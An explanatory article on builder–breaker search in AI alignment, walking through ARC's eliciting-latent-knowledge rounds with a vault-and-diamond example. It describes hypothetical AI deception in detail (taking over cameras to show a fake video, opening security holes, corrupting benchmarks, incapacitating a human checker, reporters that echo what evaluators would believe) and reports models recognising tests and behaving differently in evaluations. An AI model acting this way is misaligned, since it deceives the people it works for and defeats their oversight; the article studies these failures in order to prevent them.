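# Builder–breaker search: testing AI alignment proposals by looking for counterexamples

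## What an alignment proposal is and why people try to break one

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), said in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. Under this definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes.

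An alignment proposal describes a way of training or using an AI system that is meant to make it do what its developers intend. A rough example is "Ask people to rate the system's behaviour, then train it to earn high ratings". This omits many details, but it is specific enough for someone to work out what kind of system the training might produce and whether that system could be dangerous.

Builder–breaker search is a way of assessing such proposals by argument. A builder states a proposal and defends it, and a breaker looks for a scenario in which it fails. If the breaker finds one, the builder repairs or replaces the proposal, and the breaker tries again. One researcher can play both roles. The names come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which ARC published in December 2021. Christiano had described the procedure in an essay earlier that year.

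### Why not simply test the proposal?

Another way to test a proposal is to train a system in the proposed way and see how it behaves. Developers do this all the time, and some researchers think it will be enough. In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quoted Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He reasoned that companies release many models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so they can learn and recover from repeated failures.

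That argument works as long as people can see the failures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried. Developers have a correct answer to train against when a person can read a record of what a model did and see what went wrong, but not when the model's work is too complex for anyone to follow. Hubinger thought that people could still check the models of late 2025 directly, so those models' good behaviour was little evidence of what would happen once people could not. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer much the same thing, describing the field as still working "on easy mode".

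ARC worried that any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they become able to. Christiano and colleagues wrote that researchers might get neither a clear warning nor enough time to devise a replacement.

Rare failures are a separate difficulty because training and testing establish only how a system behaves on average over the situations developers sampled. Christiano asked Filan to imagine a system that behaves well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing people. No realistic number of tests would catch this failure.

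Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Anthropic's audit of its own model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

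It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a safety test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, whether or not this was true, greatly raised or lowered its results. It is reassuring that the models behaved better in real use, but the test scores would still have been inaccurate forecasts of that behaviour.

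Testing is still useful, but its limits give researchers a reason to ask in advance under what conditions a proposal would fail. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique has such conditions. The usual response is defence in depth, which means combining several techniques because no single one guarantees safety. But a combination protects people only to the extent that its techniques fail in different circumstances, and researchers can't tell whether they do without knowing how each one fails.

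### Christiano's method

In his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Christiano wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. An AI that does mediocre work or misreads an instruction doesn't count. He also wants the solution to be competitive, meaning that it uses little more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. If a safe method needs far more, developers have a strong incentive to use the unsafe one.

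The researcher alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. If they can tell any such story, they reject the algorithm, even if they consider the story unlikely. This worst-case standard is similar to the one theoretical computer scientists use when they judge an algorithm by how long it takes on the worst possible input.

His first example is a simple proposal based on human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate these predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating. The proposal is appealing because the raters only have to recognise a good outcome,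 without understanding the AI's actions, which may be very complicated.

The story of how it fails has four steps:

1. The predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do.
2. Some plans therefore acquire influence in ways that are obvious to the model and invisible to people.
3. That influence is enough to take over the cameras and feed them a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction can look much better than any future the AI could actually bring about, so it earns the highest rating, and the search selects the plan that covertly gathers resources and stages it.

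No part of the system malfunctions in this story. The predictions are accurate, since the cameras will show that video. The rating model correctly predicts that people will like it. The search works as designed, and the resulting AI deceives the people it works for.

Christiano fills in details to check whether the story is consistent. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its task was to design a new computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster's performance. Such details can expose a contradiction that the short version hid, but in this case he found none. He thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and he did not claim to know when. For his purposes,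 it was enough that the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world.

The builder can respond by training AI assistants to point out consequences that raters overlooked. In Christiano's next story, a model has learned facts about events off camera, such as what code is running on a particular computer. It learned them through an enormous search over possible models of physics, and nobody can divide that search into pieces small enough for an assistant to explain. The developers can either refuse to use this knowledge, which makes their system uncompetitive, or use it without being able to inspect it, which makes the faked video possible again.

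### Why the worst case may be easier to study

The worst-case standard is much harder to meet than "works in practice", and Christiano accepted that meeting it might be impossible. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every story he could think of. He still gave three reasons why the problem might be easier in this form.

One reason to try to break a proposal is speed. Thinking of a single way that an algorithm could fail often takes less effort than training models and running experiments to find out how it behaves in practice. A researcher can go through many proposals in the time that one experiment takes.

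Simple cases also become worth studying. An algorithm that has to work everywhere has to work in a toy world, so the breaker can choose the simplest world that causes problems for it and reason about that world exactly. Christiano thinks capable models will probably contain pieces of reasoning that resemble these simple cases, even if real neural networks are too messy to do anything as tidy as simulating physics from the bottom up. He also had never seen an alignment method that worked *because* the model's thinking was complicated. These reasons make starting with simple cases a reasonable bet, but they don't prove that it will work. He allowed that a method could handle simple thinking and fail on complex thinking, in which case the research would have to move on to the complex kind.

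The last reason to try to break proposals is to find one that doesn't depend on forecasts. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. An algorithm that has survived a very wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working whatever form AI takes and however quickly it advances.

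Christiano recommended doing this theoretical work in parallel with experiments, partly because he saw perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. He also expected practical work to take far more effort than theory in the end.

### Who uses it

ARC built its research around the method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about training a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot see. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Christiano and colleagues present their work as a game between a builder and a breaker, and write that this game does for them what proof does in theoretical fields and experiment does in empirical ones. They acknowledge a predecessor, the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, set out in 2015, but they accept stranger counterexamples than he does and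 do not claim that the method is necessary. ARC soon invited the public to play the builder. Its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described, so that a breaker would need a new one.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggests playing the game at least for a while on the whole question of how to avoid a catastrophe from AI before settling on one part. The field has a list of recognised sub-problems but no agreed plan that fits them together, so someone who solves one cannot be sure the solution will be useful.

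Demski also reads the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, so the builder tries to avoid throwing away a good plan while the breaker tries to avoid accepting a bad one. On this reading, the breaker should look for counterexamples that challenge a proposal's central idea and rule out as many similar proposals as possible, rather than for the quickest win. A counterexample describes a failure that the proposal does not rule out, without predicting that it will happen. Newcomers sometimes miss this when they read that an AI trained by reward might seize control of its own reward signal, and conclude that researchers expect it to.

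Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions. If developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds, for example, it might come to care about diamonds or about the reward process. Turner thinks the outcome depends on details of training that experiments could investigate, and that players too often reject the simple approach instead of asking what would make it work. Demski replied that the builder is free to argue this, so players who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly. This describes the rules fairly when the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, as Demski allows builders to do. Under the worst-case standard, though, the builder can't reply that a failure is unlikely, so Turner's complaint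 has more force.

As Demski notes, this is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, especially analytic philosophy. One writer proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, and another imagines a person whose justified belief is true only by luck. The method also resembles threat modelling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before relying on it. Some advice for breakers comes from this practice, such as imagining a clever human in the AI's place and asking how that person would get around the safeguards. If no ordinary person could, the breaker can imagine that the person has ten copies of themselves and thinks ten times as fast.

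Other people use the game mainly for teaching. In one workshop version, a participant proposes building an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what the developers will do with it. If a rival company builds an AI six months later that does act, the oracle will have done nothing to prevent the harm. The builder then amends the plan so that the oracle predicts which research programmes are dangerous and advises on how to persuade the people running them to stop. The breaker then looks for a flaw in the amended plan.

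John Wentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) recommends the builder–breaker game to help newcomers get past what he considers bad first ideas. He guessed that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some form of training an AI to help align AI. Hubinger replied that these were not bad ideas, but that each was an entire research topic and not yet an idea for solving alignment. Wentworth thought that newcomers typically take about five years to get from their first idea to a plausibly useful one. That summer he trained about a dozen people in the MATS programme, partly with a version of the game called the Alignment Game Tree, in which players propose solutions, look for problems with them and suggest patches. He estimated that the programme had saved the median participant about three years.

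He called that impression very tentative and subjective, and he had no comparison group. The other evidence is similar. One entrant in ARC's contest reviewed *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and wrote that most of its value had come from seeing the builder–breaker method in action.

Radford Neal, commenting on Wentworth's post, saw a risk in teaching this way. If an experienced researcher gives a newcomer a mistaken reason why an idea fails, the newcomer may never discover the mistake, because they have learned to accept such dismissals. Wentworth answered that he gives his trainees very little feedback on their ideas for this reason. He thinks people should play the builder–breaker game with their peers and learn to look for holes in their own plans.

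## How one round works: the vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues gave the builder–breaker game fixed rules in their work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The strategies they considered add a component called a reporter to an existing model. People put questions to the reporter, and it is supposed to answer from what the model knows. A round has five moves:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
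2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope the training will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They may ask for more details and look for a contradiction in them, or argue that the training would produce the desired reporter after all.

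If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample, and if it fails, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the builder can often revise the desired reporter first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter. The players return to the strategy or the test case only when neither can improve their description of what the training would produce.

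### The vault

The vault in ARC's running example holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving devices, which can work together to stop very sophisticated thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the devices well enough to protect the diamond, so they leave that to an AI.

The AI relies on a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. As in the first example from Christiano's earlier essay, the AI searches for the actions whose forecast video people would rate highest. People can understand some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and they can judge those only by the video.

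The AI could therefore fake the picture, as in that example, or replace the diamond with a fake. Either way, the video would get the same rating as a video of a safe diamond.

The owners could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't want to depend on them, because extra sensors may stop working once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough. The owners would also be in a dangerous contest, adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. Sending someone to look inside the vault has the same weakness, because that person is effectively another sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

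Asking the AI what happened could avoid this contest. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has left with it. Somewhere in making that forecast, it must have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room. The people rating the plan don't need to understand the tampering if they can get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can reject any plan for which the answer is no. The question is also easy to understand because it concerns an ordinary fact about the world, so nobody has to settle what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

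Some evidence suggests that real models contain knowledge that their answers don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two findings from 2022: language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether statements are true, without training on labels for those internal states. These findings support the premise that models have such knowledge, but they don't establish that a reporter trained in any particular way would elicit it.

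### The builder's first strategy

We can picture the predictor as first inferring what is going on and then turning that into a video. The developers attach the reporter after the inference step, so that it can use everything the predictor has inferred, including whatever the video leaves out. They then have to train the reporter to answer honestly.

People can't train the reporter on the cases that matter most, because they don't know the right answers. The builder therefore proposes training it only on easy cases, in which a much weaker AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. This AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to them. People write questions about each clip and answer them, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.

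The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight. The predictor must already understand the situation to forecast the video, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions might be to put that understanding into words.

### The breaker's test case

The breaker now has to describe a world in which this strategy fails. Most facts about that world, such as who is president, don't affect the strategy. The breaker only needs to specify how the predictor works and how the people who label the clips decide on their answers. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the labelers both use Bayes nets.

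A Bayes net is a diagram of things that might be true, called nodes, and how they depend on each other. Each node has several possible values. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies how likely each of a node's values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Someone who observes the values of a few nodes can calculate how likely each value of the others is, which is called inference. Inference in a large net can take an enormous amount of computation, but for this purpose it is enough to imagine listing every possible combination of values and working out its probability.

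Suppose that before watching a clip, a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief will take the diamond and a separate 0.1% chance that someone has hacked the camera to show a diamond whatever happens. They then see a diamond on the screen. Given what they see, the diamond can be gone only if both things happened, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The total probability of seeing a diamond was 0.9 + 0.0001 = 0.9001, so the person now gives the theft a probability of 0.0001 ÷ 0.9001, or about one in 9,000. This is a reasonable conclusion for someone whose net contains only these facts.

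The predictor's net could be much more detailed. Some of its nodes might represent familiar facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, while others represent details such as the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the proposed actions to their actual values, calculates the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to forecast the rest of the video. If the forecast shows a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in those probabilities. In the invented case, the predictor might calculate that this sequence of commands will corrupt the camera's memory, and so assign a very high probability to the diamond being gone.

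The people who label the clips see the whole video and the actions. They do inference in their own net and answer each question from the relevant nodes.

### Two reporters that could come out of the same training

The builder wants training to produce a direct translator, a reporter that answers from what the predictor has worked out. It converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the human net, then answers the question from the nodes a person would have used. For example, the human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. To translate, the reporter searches the points for the diamond and checks which human category its location belongs to. If the diamond is in the robber's bag, the reporter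 will answer accordingly, even if the video shows the robber being stopped.

Christiano and colleagues have no precise general account of how to translate between nets, or of why a translation should exist. The breaker can work without such an account by choosing test cases where it is clear what an honest answer would be.

The breaker's bad reporter is a human simulator. It takes the video and the actions from the predictor, ignores everything else the predictor has worked out, and answers with what a person would conclude from the video and actions alone. In the invented case, it would put the chance of a theft at about one in 9,000, while the direct translator would report that the diamond was almost certainly gone.

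If the predictor has to forecast videos with people in them, it may already contain a model of human reasoning that the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this. The reporter could also learn to model people by itself, which they think is harder to prevent because blocking its access to the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop it from doing so.

### What the training scores reward

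Suppose the developers train the reporter on 1,000 clips, again an invented number, and people label every clip correctly. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. The training score depends only on whether the answers match the labels, so the developers can't use it to tell the two reporters apart.

Suppose 20 of the clips fooled the people who labelled them. The direct translator gives the true answer for those clips, so training counts those 20 answers as wrong. The human simulator makes the same 20 mistakes as the people and gets a perfect score.

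After training, a stronger AI takes over the vault. Five of 100 later clips contain a theft that nobody could detect from the video and the actions. The human simulator misses exactly those five.

| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training clips, all labelled correctly | matches 1,000 labels | matches 1,000 labels |
| 1,000 training clips, 20 of them mislabelled | matches 980 labels | matches 1,000 labels |
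| 100 later clips, 5 with undetectable thefts | right about all 100 | right about 95 |

A 5% error rate might be tolerable if the AI chose its plans at random, but it searches for the plan with the best-looking result. Suppose the 100 clips are forecasts for 100 plans that it is comparing. Of the 95 clips that people can judge correctly, some show an empty pedestal and others show a safe diamond in a room full of smoke and broken glass. The other five show a diamond in a spotless room, because a faked picture can be made to look perfect. The human simulator also reports that the diamond is safe in all five, so the search will choose one of those plans, and the diamond will be gone.

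The developers added a reporter to stop the AI from being rewarded for fooling the camera. If the reporter turns out to be a human simulator, the AI still has that incentive.

### How much do mislabelled clips matter?

Researchers disagree about whether the mistakes or the tie is the deeper problem. Yudkowsky has emphasised the mistakes. He seemed tentatively optimistic about dealing with them in current systems, but expected that modelling the person who produced the labels would always be the best way for a sufficiently powerful AI to match them.

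Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside, partly because the strategy could fail even without them. They also thought developers had several promising ways to reduce them. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and leave the clip out if the person is no longer sure. They could also look for the few clips that most influence how the reporter answers confusing questions, and relabel or discard them.

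The error rate a strategy can tolerate depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 clips are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no mistakes in the training set. The 2% rate in the invented example is hundreds of times too high for that. Christiano and colleagues also expected that a strategy that favoured the direct translator with perfect labels would still favour it if there were few enough mistakes.

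*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains theorems about both cases. It calls an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgements an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent (roughly, one that performs well throughout the training conditions) is an evaluation simulator. This fits the example with 20 mislabelled clips, as long as those mistakes follow some pattern. It is also a reason to be cautious about tolerating a few mistakes, because training would have to favour honesty strongly enough to accept a reporter that scores slightly below the best available.

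If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This second theorem assumes the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so the builder could avoid this result by finding a training method that isn't.

### Who wins the round?

The builder can now reply, and some counterexamples are easy to dismiss. For example, the breaker might describe a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". This reporter would also get a perfect score on training data from 2021. But developers normally use regularisation, which discourages a model from learning needlessly complicated rules, and Christiano and colleagues think realistic regularisation would rule this reporter out.

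The human simulator is harder to dismiss. It follows one simple rule in every situation, and that rule in a sense correctly describes how people produced the labels. The builder can repeat that translating the predictor's understanding seems more natural, but this doesn't establish that training would find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't tell whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator, and under the worst-case standard that uncertainty is enough for the breaker to win.

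The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes a very general approach for the breaker, called "get what you train for". If the builder proposes to train a model to minimise some measure of error, the breaker should consider a model that chooses its answers to minimise exactly that measure. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the proposal would work even if it did. In this round, the measure was disagreement with people's answers, and the human simulator's answers match those perfectly.

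The builder therefore needs a new strategy. One option is to find training clips on which the two reporters would give different answers and the developers know which answer is true. Another is to change the training to favour the direct translator even when both reporters answer every training question the same way. The builder tries both in the later rounds on ELK.

### How precise do the players have to be?

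In this round, the builder didn't say how many clips to use or what kind of neural network the reporter was, and the breaker didn't write out either Bayes net. They could leave these out because the human simulator would defeat the strategy whatever the details were.

The builder usually starts with a broad idea, such as training only on clips that people are sure about, and the breaker tries to find a counterexample to every version of it. If this proves difficult, the builder chooses a more specific version, which is easier to attack. Either player may be vague to save time, but must be able to supply more detail if needed. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician writing an informal proof in the expectation that someone could formalise it. They would take a breaker's inability to make a vague counterexample precise as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

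The contest applied a similar rule. Entrants could submit a very broad idea if they also supplied a counterexample that defeated the whole category. Otherwise, they had to give at least one version precise enough for ARC to see how to implement it.

Christiano and colleagues worked out an example in the Game of Life to check that their argument still held when made precise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead in the next step. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing totals by supposing that objects are moving around. One kind of object, for example, has a size of five and moves diagonally.

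The predictor in this world has learned the actual rules. It considers possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with the observed totals, and assigns probabilities to the rest. Suppose someone asks whether the diagonal object is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator converts each history into totals, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and reports the probability that person would give to the object being there. Christiano and colleagues wrote short pseudocode for both procedures. Because different grids can have the same totals, the two reporters can disagree about a question with a definite answer, as they can in the vault.

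### Isn't a Bayes net unrealistic?

A real neural network probably doesn't do inference in one large Bayes net. It might use rough rules and correlations, apply different models in different situations, or do something that nobody has thought of. People don't reason with Bayes nets either. A builder might therefore ask why anyone should reject a strategy because it fails in a world where the network uses a Bayes net.

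Christiano and colleagues' first answer is that the test case contains no contradiction and is physically possible. Because a predictor could work this way, the worst-case standard requires the strategy to work for one that does. To argue in the fifth move that a scenario is implausible, the builder has to find something wrong with the scenario itself.

Christiano and colleagues also think it would be odd for a strategy to work on realistic predictors but fail on this one. The strategy doesn't mention Bayes nets, nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie, and an honest reporter is unusually easy to describe in this case. They expect a realistic predictor to do something similar to Bayes-net inference some of the time, along with much else, so any solution would probably have to deal with this difficulty anyway. ARC also used other test cases, including a model that makes deductions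 from premises generated by a neural network, and Christiano and colleagues found that similar counterexamples applied to every simple case they considered.

They do acknowledge that messiness could affect when a failure appears. As a deliberate caricature, they imagine a method that works on predictors whose Bayes net has fewer than a billion parameters. The method might work on a realistic system with up to a trillion parameters, because most of them wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

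These answers are convincing as a defence of the worst-case standard, but someone who only wants a strategy that will probably work has less reason to accept them. Real networks might represent the world in a way that makes direct translation easy to learn, and the first strategy might succeed on all of them. Christiano and colleagues think that messiness is more likely to make an honest reporter harder to train, but they offer no experiment to support this judgement.

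The builder can also make a more specific objection, for example that the Bayes net leaves out something important about how people learn, and demand a test case that includes it. The breaker then has to supply one. The breaker can add complications too, so a strategy that works for Bayes nets may still fail in a later round. Christiano and colleagues planned to move on to much messier systems if they ever solved the simple cases, and they expected to need experiments by then.

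## The later rounds on eliciting latent knowledge

In the opening round, every label came from someone who saw only the video and the actions, so the builder now looks for clips that would mislead a viewer, along with true answers from another source.

### Better data

The person who set up the deception could supply that answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the clips. They imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gets this clip wrong, because the operator labeled it. A direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor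 has worked out what the operator did.

The breaker replies with a better human simulator, a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net. The operator came up with the trick using ordinary human knowledge, so an observer who patiently checked all 100 vulnerabilities would have found it, and the reporter can match that observer. It will miss a trick only if the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. No training clip favours the direct translator any more. But if a stronger AI finds an attack after training that depends on knowledge missing from the human net, the reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. For example, an obscure fact about transistors might let the AI corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

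The builder can try to add the missing knowledge by having AI assistants help people form hypotheses, run experiments and follow arguments, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". With this help, people could devise tricks that nobody could have understood before and correctly label the clips that show them. A reporter limited to the original human net would get those clips wrong.

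Training such assistants safely is itself an alignment problem. Proposed methods include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to these methods. In this round, the breaker grants that they work as well as anyone could hope, because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even then.

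The breaker's counterexample is a case where training a model to explain its predictions takes far more computation than training it only to predict. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. People doing science change their understanding in steps that they can follow. There is no particular reason why both processes should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more computation to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does.

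A competitive proposal would then have only enough budget to teach people part of what the predictor has learned. The new bad reporter does its best inference in the best net that people could reach within that budget. It matches every label but misses any tampering that depends on the rest of the predictor's knowledge. A developer with an unlimited budget could ignore this counterexample. The builder could also answer it by showing that people can learn, on a similar budget, whatever gradient descent learns. Christiano and colleagues would accept that answer as valid, but they didn't see how the builder could show this.

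The last data strategy is to let people adopt what gradient descent finds. A speculative method called imitative generalisation learns to predict what people would forecast after adopting each possible change to their model of the world, then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts. If this worked, people would have the best model that the computing budget could find, even if science could never have found it with the same budget. They could use it to operate the vault and label the clips, and the reporter from the previous round would get some of those clips wrong.

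The breaker's answer is ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that people will learn more from the search about things like transistors, while "diamond" and "robber" keep their old meanings. But the net that forecasts best may not need these concepts and may leave them out. It could also keep a node under its old name with a new meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have excellent forecasts of what the camera will show but couldn't tell whether the diamond is in the room.

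### Ontology identification

This may not be final, since people would still have the net and could study how it makes its forecasts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules alone. With the running code to study, they might find the parts that correspond to ordinary life in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it.

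However, even if people would recognise a correct match, that doesn't show how to train a reporter. The researchers wanted to describe how people would know that a match was correct, for any net the breaker might give them, but they had no such description. Without one, a search for a reporter can still end with a human simulator.

ARC calls this problem ontology identification. The model makes predictions by doing inference in its own terms, and people have to work out how those terms correspond to theirs. Ontology identification is a special case of ELK, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were interested in it long before ARC was.

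The usual illustration of a mismatch between a model's concepts and ours is a model that represents the world as atoms while people see solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for building examples but don't think it is very likely. Another model might forecast events from general principles about society that never refer to individual people. Christiano's group worries most about a messy mismatch, where the model's concepts are neither simply more detailed nor simply more abstract than human ones. Researchers can recognise some structures inside a large language model, but not many others. According to the report, it is possible that the model mostly uses human concepts that researchers haven't located yet, and also possible that some of its workings have no short explanation.

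Solving ontology identification might not solve ELK. A predictor might train a smaller model to help it make a forecast, and a reporter that understands the predictor might still be unable to report what the smaller model has learned. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a method for ontology identification would extend to this case, but they were too unsure to say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

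### Penalties on bad reporters

The builder's other option is to change the training by adding a penalty that depends on how a reporter is built or how it computes its answers. If both reporters match the labels equally well, training will favour the one with the smaller penalty.

In these rounds, the breaker builds counterexamples mainly by making the predictor's net larger. A human simulator's computation depends mostly on the human net, which stays the same, while a direct translator may need more computation as the predictor's net grows.

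Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net, while the simulator has to contain the entire human net. Developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need only a few concepts.

But translation has no obvious upper limit on its complexity. In the Game of Life example, a direct translator has to store the whole pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells doubles what it has to store. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter, so the penalty favours it.

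Penalizing computation time comes closer to working. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to do inference in the human net, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But a bigger predictor slows the translator down, because with ten trillion nodes, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. If the human simulator took the same time regardless of the predictor's size, that would be enough for a counterexample.

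The direct translator may take less computation time than the human simulator that the operator's tricks failed to rule out. That simulator does the best inference it can, which may take more computation as the predictor becomes more capable. The direct translator can instead reuse the predictor's inference, and the computation this saves may also grow with the predictor's capability.

The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require very hard inference. This is plausible, because many hard questions don't help the builder. For example, nobody can realistically recover the text of a well-encrypted message, so the direct translator couldn't answer a question about it either. The builder needs questions that the direct translator can answer quickly but every kind of human simulator would answer slowly.

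Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might find such questions, so they left this case partly open. They also relaxed the requirement for the builder. The fastest reporter wouldn't have to be honest, as long as it needed a direct translator inside it to be fast. Developers might then be able to extract the translator and use it on its own.

**Late-computed variables.** The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. A reporter that depends on this forecast is suspicious, because the direct translator can use the earlier results from which the predictor derived it. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for the computation needed to produce its inputs as well as for its own computation.

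Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips some time later. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond isn't there" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether anything will reveal the theft by the end of the video.

The breaker imagines a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the time of the tampering, it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal the diamond, but people will believe it is safe either way. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell either what is true or what people will believe can then answer "the diamond is safe". It needs less computation than the direct translator, so the penalty favors the answer the builder wanted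 to prevent.

Developers could penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with, which should favour a direct translator over a human simulator. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and it would produce gibberish if those nodes meant something else. The human simulator reads only the parts of the predictor that represent the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

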